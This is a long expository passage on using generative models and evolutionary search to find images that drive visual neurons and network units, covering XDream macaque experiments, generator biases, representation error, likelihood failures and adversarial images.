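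In principle, one could estimate the gradient by changing one colour value at a time. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, so at five images per second a single estimate would take about 11 hours. With a code of 4,096 numbers, it would take about 14 minutes. These times would be enough only if the neuron always responded to an image in the same way, but real neurons are noisy. If a neuron fires 20 times on average and its spikes follow a Poisson distribution, the spike count has a standard deviation of about 4.5. To distinguish a 1% rise in the average from chance, the experimenter would have to show each version about 4,000 times.

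The search therefore has to make large changes and learn from a few thousand presentations. Large random changes to pixels produce static, but a large change to a generator's code usually produces another coherent picture. A latent space may also correspond more closely to neural responses. *Using generative models of naturalistic scenes to sample neural population tuning manifolds* reports that a deep generative model's latent variables had stronger linear relationships with neural activity than other compressed forms of the images did.

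### How XDream works

*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced XDream, a method that combines the fc6 generator from DGN-AM with a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm.

1. The search starts with 40 codes of 4,096 numbers each, which produce blurry grey textures.
2. The generator turns each code into an image.
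3. A monkey keeps its eyes on a small spot while each image appears for a tenth of a second, mixed with the same number of reference pictures. Implanted electrodes record the neuron's spikes from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the image appears, and the program subtracts the background firing rate.
4. The ten codes with the highest firing rates pass unchanged into the next generation.
5. The program makes 30 new codes, each a mixture of two parents in proportions of 75% and 25%. Codes with higher firing rates are more likely to become parents.
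6. Each number in a new code has a one in four chance of a random change, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.75. The search then returns to step 2.

The monkey sees the ten surviving images again in the next generation, so a code that did well by chance is likely to drop out. A session lasted one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the spot, and ran for up to 250 generations, or 10,000 presentations of synthetic images.

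Ponce and colleagues first tested XDream on units in CaffeNet, without using the network's gradients. In all four layers tested, the evolved images usually activated the units more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs. One can work out the best possible images for first-layer units from the weights, and the evolved images resembled them.

### The macaque experiments

Most of the experiments targeted the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to complex shapes such as faces. Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments there in six macaques, some recording from a single neuron and others from a small group near one electrode. The response to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of the experiments, and the average rise ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals. Responses to the reference pictures stayed stable or fell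 slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more active overall.

The comparison with natural images is less one-sided. The strongest responses to synthetic and reference images differed significantly in only 25 of the 46 experiments, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in 24 of these. The reference pictures came from sets of 108 or 2,550, which probably did not include the best natural image for each neuron. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) later tested a network unit that detects goldfish. The best of 10,000 random photographs produced an activation of 30.67, the best of 1.4 million produced 40.55, and the evolved image produced 72.42. A monkey neuron might likewise respond more strongly to the evolved image than to any photograph, but a few thousand photographs are too few to establish this.

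For one neuron, the search evolved similar images on three different days, each showing a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. Of the ten natural images that neuron responded to most strongly, out of 2,550, half showed the head and torso of a monkey. At another site, a photograph of a staff member in a protective mask and gown, who visited the monkeys daily, drew a slightly stronger response than the evolved images, which bore some resemblance to this person. For other sites, the search evolved less recognisable images, such as a small black square or a black dot on a tan background.

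Ponce and colleagues ran two checks that did not depend on how the pictures looked to people. In one, they used the fc6 layer of AlexNet to find the photographs most similar, moderately similar and least similar to an evolved image, then showed them to the same neuron. The neuron responded most strongly to the most similar photographs, though less strongly than to the evolved images. The evolved image therefore contains some information about how the neuron responds to other pictures.

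The other check used the primary visual cortex, or V1, where neurons are known to prefer edges at particular angles. In six experiments on a seventh monkey, the mix of angles in the evolved images had an average correlation of 0.59 with the preferences the team had measured using striped patterns. When they shuffled the data, the correlation was 0.01.

Some images also contained a patch of the same shape in the same place, right of centre, which appeared in some of the simulated searches too. Ponce and colleagues attribute the patch to a fault in the generator and say that it was easy to recognise and did not affect their interpretation. Subtler artefacts of the generator could go unnoticed.

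The evolved images were rarely lifelike, and Ponce and colleagues suggest that neurons may be tuned to extremes beyond anything an animal would normally see. The generator may also be a cause. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, which used the same generator, notes that untrained points in its latent space can produce pictures that resemble no particular object. Ponce and colleagues leave open whether the search found the best image for any neuron, and whether a neuron has a single best image.

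### Comparing generators and optimisers

Recording time is too scarce to test every design choice on animals, so Xiao and Kreiman used units in image networks as stand-ins for neurons and gave the search no access to the networks' weights.

In a 2019 paper, Xiao and Kreiman compared eight generators, each trained to invert a different layer of CaffeNet, with a search over raw pixels. The generators that inverted the fourth layer or above reached similar activations, except that the one for the final layer did somewhat worse. The pixel search did poorly on units in most layers but matched the generators on units in the second layer, which respond to simpler patterns. A generator trained on photographs of places also did about as well as one trained on ImageNet. In the DGN-AM experiments, however, the fc6 generator produced far more coherent objects than the one for the fifth layer. Two generators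 can therefore excite a unit about equally while giving quite different impressions of what it detects.

The best optimiser depended on how noisy the responses were. Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with finite differences, which estimate the gradient from small changes to the code, and with natural evolution strategies, which shift a whole distribution of codes towards the more successful ones. Without noise, both alternatives did better than the genetic algorithm in CaffeNet's later layers. With noisy simulated spikes, averaging about 20 for a good image, the genetic algorithm did at least as well as the alternatives in every layer tested, and finite differences often failed to find good images. Even when a good image produced only five spikes, the genetic algorithm found images that activated about half the units more strongly than any ImageNet photograph did, except in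 the deepest layer tested.

Searches from different starting codes reached similar activations but produced different images. In the later layers, an image generated from a code halfway between two of these solutions activated the unit less than either solution did, so a unit may have several separate peaks. Xiao and Kreiman warn that even a varied set of optimal images does not fully describe a neuron, because it does not separate the features that matter from their context or from changes that the neuron ignores.

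### A different generator evolves different images

In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) tested whether the choice of generator changes the result in a brain. They alternated between two searches throughout the session, both for the same neuron or small group of neurons. One search used XDream's generator, which tends to produce textures without complete objects. The other used BigGAN, an adversarial network that produces realistic pictures of single objects from a code of 256 numbers. Both used the same evolutionary algorithm, with a step size suited to each latent space.

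The table covers 154 paired sessions in two macaques. V4 is an intermediate stage of visual processing, and the posterior inferior temporal cortex is a later one. A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly (p < 0.01) above its level in the first two generations.

| Area | Paired sessions | Successes with XDream's generator | Successes with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
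| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 106 | 67 | 65 |

BigGAN's first images produced stronger responses than those from XDream's generator, which left less room for a rise, but its final images produced weaker responses in V1 and V4. An experiment with BigGAN alone might have suggested that V1 neurons could not guide a search. In the posterior inferior temporal cortex, the two generators' final images produced equally strong responses. When both searches succeeded, the average final response was 82% of the session's maximum for each generator.

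The two generators produced very different pictures. For one site in this area, XDream's generator evolved a brown curved surface and BigGAN evolved something like a bird on grass. Both excited the site about equally, and the bird's neck had a similar curved edge. Wang and Ponce conclude that such neurons respond to local features like this edge rather than to whole objects. A scientist who had seen only the bird might have concluded that the site responds to birds.

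The evidence for common features is statistically clear but weak. Pairs of pictures evolved for the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, measured using the features of an image network, compared with 0.397 for pairs evolved for different sites. The standard deviation was about 0.08 in each group. The parts of the images most closely related to firing had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and 0.004 for different sites. Wang and Ponce think it less likely that a neuron responds to several unrelated things, but they do not rule it out. Recording each neuron's response to the common fragment alone would be a more direct test.

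In the posterior inferior temporal cortex, images from XDream's generator produced stronger firing between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, while BigGAN's images produced stronger firing from 110 milliseconds onwards. The searches maximised the average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds, so an objective that counted only early or late spikes might have favoured one generator over the other.

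In further experiments, Wang and Ponce varied the final BigGAN code along 10 to 20 directions. After successful searches, firing followed a bell-shaped curve along 52% of the directions that significantly affected it, compared with 25% after weak searches. The successful searches had therefore probably come close to a local peak, though only among the images that BigGAN can make.

The two generators differ in design, training and the features they encode, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. In every layer tested, units in image networks responded more strongly to images from XDream's generator than to BigGAN's, unlike neurons in the posterior inferior temporal cortex, so these units are a poor guide to which generator works better on a brain. Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators in future experiments.

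### Searching a model of the brain

Another way around the missing gradient is to record responses to photographs, train a model to predict them, and optimise images for the model. The search can then use the model's gradient and test any number of images without an animal, but it may exploit the model's errors. Ponce and colleagues tried this for two sites in one monkey, using a linear model on AlexNet's features. The evolved images excited the sites significantly more than images optimised for the model, whether the latter were made by changing pixels or the generator's codes. The model predicted responses to photographs reasonably well, but it overestimated responses to the images optimised for it and underestimated responses to the evolved ones.

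Several methods combine brain data with a diffusion model. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) guides the sampler towards images that a model based on functional MRI predicts will activate a chosen region of the human visual cortex. Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow in voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) uses guidance to show what groups of latent variables represent, based on recordings from 58 sites in one macaque and 110 in another. The recordings come from a 2015 experiment, so they cannot include responses to the new images. *MindPilot* (2026) uses electroencephalography, which records electrical activity through the scalp, to guide a diffusion model in a closed loop.

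Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) did not use a generative model in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. Their reasons are that genetic algorithms need many repeated measurements, and that methods based on adversarial or diffusion models restrict the choice of network and training objective. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because DGN-AM showed that a generator can be connected to any target network that has a gradient. But avoiding a generator does remove one possible source of the objects in the pictures.

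Their model runs film frames through the ImageNet classifier Inception V3 and predicts each voxel's response from about 78,000 of the classifier's features. The search starts from random noise and runs for 2,500 steps. It still has a hand-made prior, because it uses the Fourier parameterisation and random transformations described earlier. Images for voxels in face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths, and those for voxels in scene-selective regions contained something like buildings and streets.

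Shinkle and Lescroart then made images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In four of the five regions, the images made for that region produced a stronger response than images made for the others. The difference was significant in three regions for one person, but only in the face region for the other. Images based on data from four people also worked in four new people, with significant differences in three regions. The images therefore affected real brains selectively, most consistently in the face region, but these comparisons don't show whether they would have produced stronger responses than photographs. The eyes and mouths in the face-region images didn't come from a generator, although Inception V3's features may have influenced how they looked.

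## What do these models capture of natural images, and what do they leave out?

XDream's generator and BigGAN gave very different pictures for the same neurons. To interpret such pictures, we need to know which natural images a generative model can produce and which of them it is likely to produce.

### How many ways photographs vary

The number of variables needed to describe a collection of images is its intrinsic dimension, which one can estimate by counting neighbours. Among points spread over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle around one point takes in four times as many neighbours. In d dimensions it takes in 2ᵈ times as many, and this holds even if the points lie on a curved surface inside a much larger space. A common estimator, which *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) describes, uses the distance Tⱼ from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour:

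1/d = average of ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over all images and over j = 1, …, k − 1,

usually with k = 20. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) puts the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet between 26 and 43, although each image has 150,528 colour values. If d is 30, an image's twentieth nearest neighbour is only about 10% farther away than its nearest. The number of examples needed to learn such a surface grows exponentially with its intrinsic dimension, so a low value helps to explain how a model can learn anything useful from a few million photographs.

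The estimate does not imply that a code of 43 numbers could reproduce any photograph, because it mainly reflects large differences between pictures and can miss a great deal of fine detail. Suppose that every colour value also varied slightly and independently, and that this variation made up 1% of the squared distance between two photographs. The collection would then vary in all 150,528 dimensions. But the extra distance would be almost the same for every pair, so it would shrink each ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) by only about 1% and raise the estimate from 30 to 30.3.

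### Representation error

The distance between an image x and the nearest image in a generator's range is the representation error:

r(x) = min ‖G(z) − x‖, taken over all codes z.

This is easy to calculate for a linear autoencoder. Suppose that an image consists of four numbers, which vary independently around zero with variances 9, 4, 1 and 0.25, and that the code has only two numbers. To minimise the squared error, the autoencoder keeps the first two numbers of the image, which have the largest variances, so its range consists of the images (z₁, z₂, 0, 0). The total variance is 14.25, and the autoencoder cannot represent 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 of it, or 8.8%. For the image (3, 2, 1, 0.5), the nearest image in the range is (3, 2, 0, 0), and the representation error is √1.25 ≈ 1.12.

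A neuron with activation a(x) = x₃ depends only on the third direction. Its activation has a standard deviation of 1 across natural images but is zero for every image in the range. The gradient with respect to the image is (0, 0, 1, 0), which becomes zero when backpropagated to the code, so the search can't change the neuron's activation.

That failure is obvious, but a neuron with a(x) = x₁ + 5x₃ is more misleading. Its activation over natural images has a variance of 9 + 25 = 34, and the third direction accounts for 74% of it. The search can change only x₁, so its pictures suggest that the neuron detects the first direction. An autoencoder can therefore preserve 91.2% of the variance in the images and still leave out most of what a neuron responds to.

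### The limit on recovering an image

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, proved how representation error limits a search through a generator's range. Their task was to reconstruct an image x* with n colour values from a much smaller number of measurements, m. Each measurement is a randomly weighted sum of the colour values, so

y = Ax* + η,

where A contains the weights and η is noise. The method searches for a code whose image would give the same measurements, by minimising ‖AG(z) − y‖. Suppose that the code has k numbers and the generator has d layers of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. Then a number of measurements proportional to kd log n is enough to guarantee, with high probability, that

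‖G(ẑ) − x*‖ ≤ 6r(x*) + 3‖η‖ + 2ε,

where ẑ is the code that the search returns and ε is the amount by which its match to the measurements falls short of the best possible. Less noise reduces the second term, and a better optimiser reduces the third. The first term never vanishes unless x* is in the generator's range, because it depends only on the generator and the image.

The proof relies on the random measurements separating different images in the range. If two of these images are a distance D apart, their measurements differ by at least γD, where we can take γ = 0.8. Let x̄ be the image in the range nearest to x*, at distance r. With high probability A at most doubles the length of x̄ − x*, so the measurements of x̄ differ from y by at most 2r + ‖η‖. The image found by the search matches y at least as well, to within ε. The measurements of the two images therefore differ by at most 4r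 + 2‖η‖ + ε, and dividing by 0.8 shows that the images themselves are at most 5r + 2.5‖η‖ + 1.25ε apart. Adding the distance r from x̄ to x* gives 6r + 2.5‖η‖ + 1.25ε, which is within the stated limit.

Bora and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits of 784 pixels, using a variational autoencoder with a code of 20 numbers. They compared it with Lasso, a standard method that assumes most pixels are blank. The autoencoder was as accurate with 25 measurements as Lasso was with 400, but it stopped improving after about 100. Lasso, which is not limited to images the autoencoder can generate, became more accurate somewhere above 500 measurements.

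To measure the representation error, the researchers gave the search the complete image. A squared error of 0.005 per pixel remained, compared with about 0.009 when the search had only 100 measurements. For face photographs of 12,288 colour values each, an adversarial network with a code of 100 numbers left an error of 0.020, compared with 0.028 from 500 measurements. The search almost perfectly recovered images that the generator itself had produced, so most of the error on real images probably came from the generator. The search may still have missed a closer image for some photographs, in which case the true representation error is lower. *Generator Surgery for Compressed Sensing* (2021) also reported that representation error dominated, and that cutting the generator to give the search more numbers to adjust reduced it. This also loosens the constraint, as StyleGAN's longer codes do.

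A similar limit applies to activation maximisation, although it has no particular image to recover. Let x* be the natural image that excites a neuron most, and suppose that the activation changes by at most L per unit of distance. The best image in the generator's range then has an activation of at least a(x*) − L r(x*), where r(x*) is the representation error. Adversarial examples show that L can be very large for a deep network, so this bound can be weak even when the representation error is small.

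### Fine detail

In the linear example, the autoencoder dropped the directions with the least variance. In photographs, these are mostly fine details, because power falls with spatial frequency. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels can be described as a sum of waves with between 1 and 128 cycles across the picture, which can be divided into seven bands, each covering a doubling of frequency. From one band to the next, the number of waves quadruples and the power of each wave falls to a quarter, so each band has about a seventh of the variance. But the finest band contains three quarters of the waves. An autoencoder that stores a quarter as many numbers as the picture has pixels could drop that whole band and lose only about a seventh of the variance, though the picture would no longer show individual hairs or blades of grass.

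The perceptual and adversarial losses bring back texture, but not the original detail. A longer code can preserve more of that detail, but it gives the diffusion model more information to learn. According to Dieleman's *Generative modelling in latent space*, there is no reliable, low-compute way to measure how hard a code is to model, so developers have to train large models repeatedly to find a good code length. They judge each code by the quality of the generated pictures, so the one they choose may not preserve the details that a particular neuron detects.

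This may be why searches with BigGAN failed in V1. Its code of 256 numbers mainly determines which object appears, so it may offer little control over the position and angle of a single edge. Searches with XDream's generator, whose code is 16 times as long, succeeded there.

### Objects that never appear

An average error over pixels doesn't show which objects are missing. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, measured this with a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. They ran it on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones and calculated the area that each kind of object covered. To summarise the difference, they used the average areas μ and their covariances Σ, for generated images (g) and training images (t):

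‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^½).

The covariances reflect which objects tend to appear together, such as beds and cushions, but not where they are in the room. For generators trained on images of bedrooms, this distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. The distance between two samples of real bedroom images was 5.57. StyleGAN, the best generator of 2019, had therefore learned fairly well what a bedroom contains and in what amounts. It produced about the right amount of bed, curtain and cushion, but too few doors, wardrobes and people.

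Bau and colleagues then looked at what happens to the missing objects. They wanted to find the image in a Progressive GAN's range that was closest to a given photograph, but searching for its code failed even for images the generator had produced. They searched instead for the values at an intermediate layer, which was easier and over 99% accurate on generated images. Every image in the generator's range passes through the later layers, so an image that those layers can't produce is outside that range.

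When a generator was used to reconstruct photographs of churches, it left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence, producing a clean scene without them rather than drawing them badly. A generator trained on bedrooms turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

These reconstructions do not quite prove that the objects are outside the generator's range. The search included a penalty that kept the intermediate values close to those the earlier layers normally produce, so a figure could be missing because of the penalty. Searches in StyleGAN's extended latent space even made a face generator reproduce cars. But activation maximisation often uses ordinary codes, and the omissions matter there. If a neuron responds to people standing in front of buildings, a search through the church generator might return a convincing picture of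 an empty doorway. Unlike a distorted figure, that picture would not show the viewer that something was wrong with the prior.

Rarity alone does not explain the omissions, since people were more common than fountains in the church photographs and the generator still neglected them. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) reviews two possible causes. One is that a discriminator of realistic size can't, in general, detect that some kinds of image are missing. The other is that adversarial training may in effect minimise KL(p_G ‖ p), the divergence of the generated distribution p_G from the real distribution p. Suppose that 1% of photographs contain people, and the generator reproduces the other 99% perfectly. The divergence is −ln 0.99, about 0.01, so learning to draw people would reduce it very little.

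The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p ‖ p_G), would be infinite for the same generator. A diffusion model's denoising error limits the divergence in this direction, so in principle a well-trained diffusion model can't omit any kind of image completely, though it can still produce some kinds much too rarely.

### Skewed training data

The proportions of different groups in the training data also affect what a search finds. PULSE, the method that sharpens blurry faces by searching StyleGAN's codes, can enlarge each side of a picture by a factor of 32, replacing each pixel with 1,024 new ones. Menon and colleagues show that visibly different faces can all shrink to the same blurry picture. The objective scores these faces equally, so the prior largely determines which one appears.

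Suppose that faces from two groups match the blurry picture equally well, and that 90% of the training photographs show one of the groups. Sampling according to Bayes' rule would return that group nine times out of ten, but a search for the single most probable face could return that group every time. PULSE confines its codes to a sphere on which all are equally probable, but this does not remove the imbalance. A generator that has learned the proportions correctly maps about 90% of the sphere to the larger group, so a search from a random starting point will probably end there more often. Menon and colleagues discuss the biases of their method and provide a model card, a standard summary of a model's performance and limitations.

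Newer models have similar problems. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that diffusion models can exaggerate the imbalances of gender, race and age in their training data. Text-to-image models also tend to draw people of a particular gender when the prompt names an occupation. Shi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features inside diffusion models that influence these attributes, then strengthened or weakened those features to change the balance of the generated images. Without such a correction, a search for images that activate a stethoscope-detecting neuron might return only male doctors, even if the neuron responds only to the stethoscope.

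### Counts and new combinations

A model can generate the right objects but combine them wrongly. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, tested this with artificial training sets whose contents they controlled. When every training image had six coloured dots, an adversarial network produced images with four to nine dots. Variational autoencoders made similar errors, so the fault was not specific to adversarial training.

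The networks also blended similar values. After training on discs that were either 30% or 40% red, they most often produced discs that were about 35% red, which had never appeared in training. When the two values were 30% and 90%, the networks did not blend them. They reproduced the size and position of the discs more precisely than the proportion of red. An extra eye or paw in an optimised picture is therefore weak evidence that the neuron prefers more than the usual number.

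Zhao and colleagues studied combinations using discs with five sizes, 81 positions and five proportions of red, about 2,000 combinations in all. Networks trained on 10 or 20 of these reproduced them almost exactly and produced few others. Networks trained on about 100 produced many new combinations while still covering nearly all of the old ones. Increasing the network from three million to 24 million parameters made almost no difference, nor did halving or doubling the number of images. In another test, a particular pair of shapes appeared in only a few of the possible colours. When the training set had 16 combinations of colours, the network mostly kept to the colours it had seen for that pair. With 81, it used all the colours almost equally, but the pair appeared about as often as before.

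The ability to combine features in new ways makes a generative model more useful as a prior than a collection of photographs. DGN-AM, for example, produced a brambling with a gazelle's horns, which no photograph would show. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, some objects come only in certain colours, and a model that mixes features freely will also produce them in others.

### When a stop sign has to be red

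Current text-to-image models often make the opposite error and produce a familiar combination when prompted for a new one. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) prompted FLUX.1 [schnell], a diffusion model, for a white stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate, with 30 images for each prompt. The objects usually came out red, and only 16.7% of the images had the requested colour. Over eight prompts, some for objects less strongly associated with red, 36.2% did.

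Mazur and colleagues traced the error to a feature inside the model that is active on red areas of the image. Features associated with the words "stop sign" increased its activation, those associated with "white" reduced it, and the increase was usually larger. They then suppressed the red feature, alone or with three of the text features that contributed to it. The table covers all eight prompts, with 240 images in each row. One person labelled the images without knowing how they had been made.

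| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three text features | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

FLUX.1 can therefore draw these objects in unusual colours, but under normal conditions it rarely does. For a few objects, the colour may be too closely tied to the rest of the model's representation to change separately. When the researchers asked for a blue strawberry on a white plate and suppressed all four features, the strawberry disappeared from all 30 images. A similar intervention also helped on FLUX.1 [dev] and, less reliably, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, in tests where a vision-language model judged the images.

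The training data probably explain much of the difference from the earlier experiments. Zhao and colleagues chose most of their combinations at random, while stop signs in photographs are nearly always red. Counting also remains a problem for newer models, since Mazur and colleagues include it among the common failures they investigated.

Such associations affect guidance too. Suppose a neuron detects stop signs of any colour, and the diffusion model makes red ones five times as probable as white ones. Under the distribution p(x) exp(βa(x)), white signs will be as common as red ones only if they activate the neuron more strongly by ln 5/β, about 1.6/β. If the neuron responds equally to both, five signs in six will be red however large β is. Someone looking at the pictures could then wrongly conclude that the neuron prefers red.

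The timing of guidance also matters. FLUX.1 [schnell] needs only four denoising steps. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. If this holds for guidance, an objective has to act early to change which object appears. But EnergyDPS passes the target network an estimate of the clean image, and that estimate is least reliable in the early steps.

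### Why a high likelihood does not mean a natural image

One might expect a good model of p(x) to expose fooling images, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model's density can be a poor guide to whether an image resembles the training data. Most of their experiments used Glow, a flow model. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image into a code of the same size, which makes it possible to calculate the density exactly:

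log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

Here p_z is a simple distribution over codes, usually Gaussian, and the second term accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x.

The researchers trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the density it assigned to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to photographs of house numbers, a subject it had not been trained on. The new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per colour value and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits. On average, Glow therefore gave the house numbers a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher than that of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

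The same thing happened when Glow was trained on pictures of clothes and tested on handwritten digits, and when it was trained on ImageNet and tested on house numbers. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, which models an image one pixel at a time, also gave higher densities to images from the collection they had not been trained on. Stopping training earlier did not help. The effect is not symmetrical, since Glow did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density after training on house numbers.

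Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the difference for a simplified flow through the averages and variances of the two collections and the curvature of the model's density. A model that has learned a Gaussian with variance 1 in every dimension shows how the variances matter. Apart from a constant, its log density averages −½ per dimension for images drawn from that Gaussian, and −⅛ for images with the same centre but a variance of only 0.25. The second group scores 0.375 nats (0.54 bits) higher per dimension because its images lie closer to the centre, although the model would hardly ever produce one. House numbers similarly vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs.

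A search that rewards only a high log p(x) may therefore favour smooth pictures with little contrast, as the old norm penalty favoured the blank average. Nalisnick and colleagues did not test diffusion models, whose samplers partly avoid the problem because they add noise and draw samples instead of maximising the density. Requiring an image's density to be close to that of ordinary photographs would not be enough either. A plain grey picture may have too high a density to pass this test, but adding the right amount of random noise could lower the density enough for it to pass, even though it would then look like static.

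## Can optimisation still exploit errors among realistic images?

A prior keeps a search away from unrealistic images, but it does not correct the objective's mistakes on realistic ones. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows a wooden spoon. A classifier recognises all of these, but also gives "wooden spoon" a probability near 1 for one in 1,000 of the other photographs. Even with a perfect prior p(x), about half of the images drawn in proportion to p(x)p(y|x) would not show a wooden spoon.

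These images are failures for someone who wants pictures of wooden spoons, but they show researchers what else the classifier responds to. They are harder to recognise as errors than fooling images, which look wrong at first sight.

### Errors that a search can find

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a generative adversarial network to produce pictures of a chosen class, then searched its latent space for pictures that a classifier would assign to a different class. Five people labelled each picture, and it counted as a success only if most of them chose the intended class and the classifier did not.

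Two of the classifiers, both for handwritten digits, came with mathematical guarantees. If no pixel changed by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, at most 35.0% of images could cause an error in one classifier and 5.8% in the other. The generated digits succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time. This does not contradict the guarantees, which cover only small changes to existing images. Other classifiers had trained on adversarial examples to make them resistant to such changes, with these results:

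| Images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of small pixel changes | Success of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces, labelled male or female | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

Song and colleagues warn that the last two columns are not directly comparable, partly because the generated images had to cause a particular wrong answer, while the pixel changes could cause any wrong answer.

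The generated digits were recognisable but not perfectly realistic. When people saw one beside a real digit, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time in one test and 78.2% in another, where guessing would give 50%. Faint faults in the generated digits might explain some of the resistant classifier's errors, but probably not most of them. Other digit classifiers correctly labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of the digits it got wrong, and these figures would be much lower if the faults caused errors in classifiers generally.

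Song and colleagues explain their success by arguing that many small changes to a code can add up to a large change in the output, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for pixels. Suppose, for example, that the activation is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in a Gaussian code, with weights of equal size. Moving each number by 0.1 in the direction that raises the activation raises it by 0.1 × √512 ≈ 2.3 standard deviations, as measured across randomly generated images. This hardly changes the length of the code, so a penalty on unusual lengths would not prevent it.

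Later work used better generators. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) altered the style and random fine detail of generated images. It reports that people could not tell the results from natural images. Training a model on the altered images improved its accuracy on ordinary ones, so the errors seem to have involved features that also matter in real photographs.

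Finding the same mistake on a photograph is more direct evidence. Augustin and colleagues did this with CLIP's confusion of viaducts and steel arch bridges. *DASH* (2025) extends the approach to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and sometimes report objects that are not there. It uses a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL to search for realistic pictures that cause such an error, then retrieves similar photographs. In a search for false reports of a bathtub, the picture changed to show a person shopping for "bathing bombs". The retrieved photographs confirmed that the errors were not limited to generated images. The search takes only 25 steps and keeps the best picture from the run, because the last one is often worse.

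Ordinary testing can miss errors that a search would find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay by Zack M. Davis, describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two high-dimensional spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no errors in 10 million random tests. But its boundary between the spheres was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes had the wrong length. Parts of the boundary therefore lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so the network misclassified some points that were exactly on one of the spheres. An optimiser can move straight towards these points, even though random sampling almost never finds them.

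### Misleading the autoencoder

The generative model can make mistakes too. This matters when a search uses an encoder's response to determine which images are natural, as the best Plug and Play version does.

In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) looked for small changes to an image that would make an autoencoder reconstruct a completely different one. Trying to match the output directly to the target image only blurred the reconstruction, but matching the target's latent code worked better. For 25 pairs of images, they tried 100 different penalties on changes to the input and measured how close the reconstruction came to the target.

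Autoencoders were much harder to mislead than classifiers. Changes of the size that mislead a classifier left the reconstruction almost unchanged, and bringing it very close to the target required heavily distorting the input. Manual tuning produced a few compromises in which the input still looked like the original and the reconstruction resembled the target. Until the input's code matched the target's, the reconstruction's similarity to the target increased roughly in proportion to the distortion.

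The classifiers' outputs before the softmax also changed in proportion to the distortion. The softmax then turned this steady change into a sudden jump in probability. An autoencoder has no final softmax, which may be why a small change never produced a dramatic failure. The networks were small, with codes of 20 numbers for handwritten digits and 100 for house numbers. The house-number networks were already much easier to mislead than the digit networks, and Tabacof and colleagues note that large, complex models generally seem more vulnerable.

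### When a weaker prior stops helping

If the objective is only partly right, the weight of the prior determines how far a search will go in exploiting its errors. As an illustration, let images differ in a single number x. The objective is x itself, the true quality of an image is x − x²/8, and the prior subtracts a penalty of βx²/2. Here β is the weight of the prior, unlike in EnergyDPS, where β was the weight of the activation. The search maximises

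x − βx²/2,

which is highest where 1 − βx = 0, or x = 1/β.

| Weight of the prior, β | Image found, x | Error in the objective, x²/8 | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12.5 | −2.5 |

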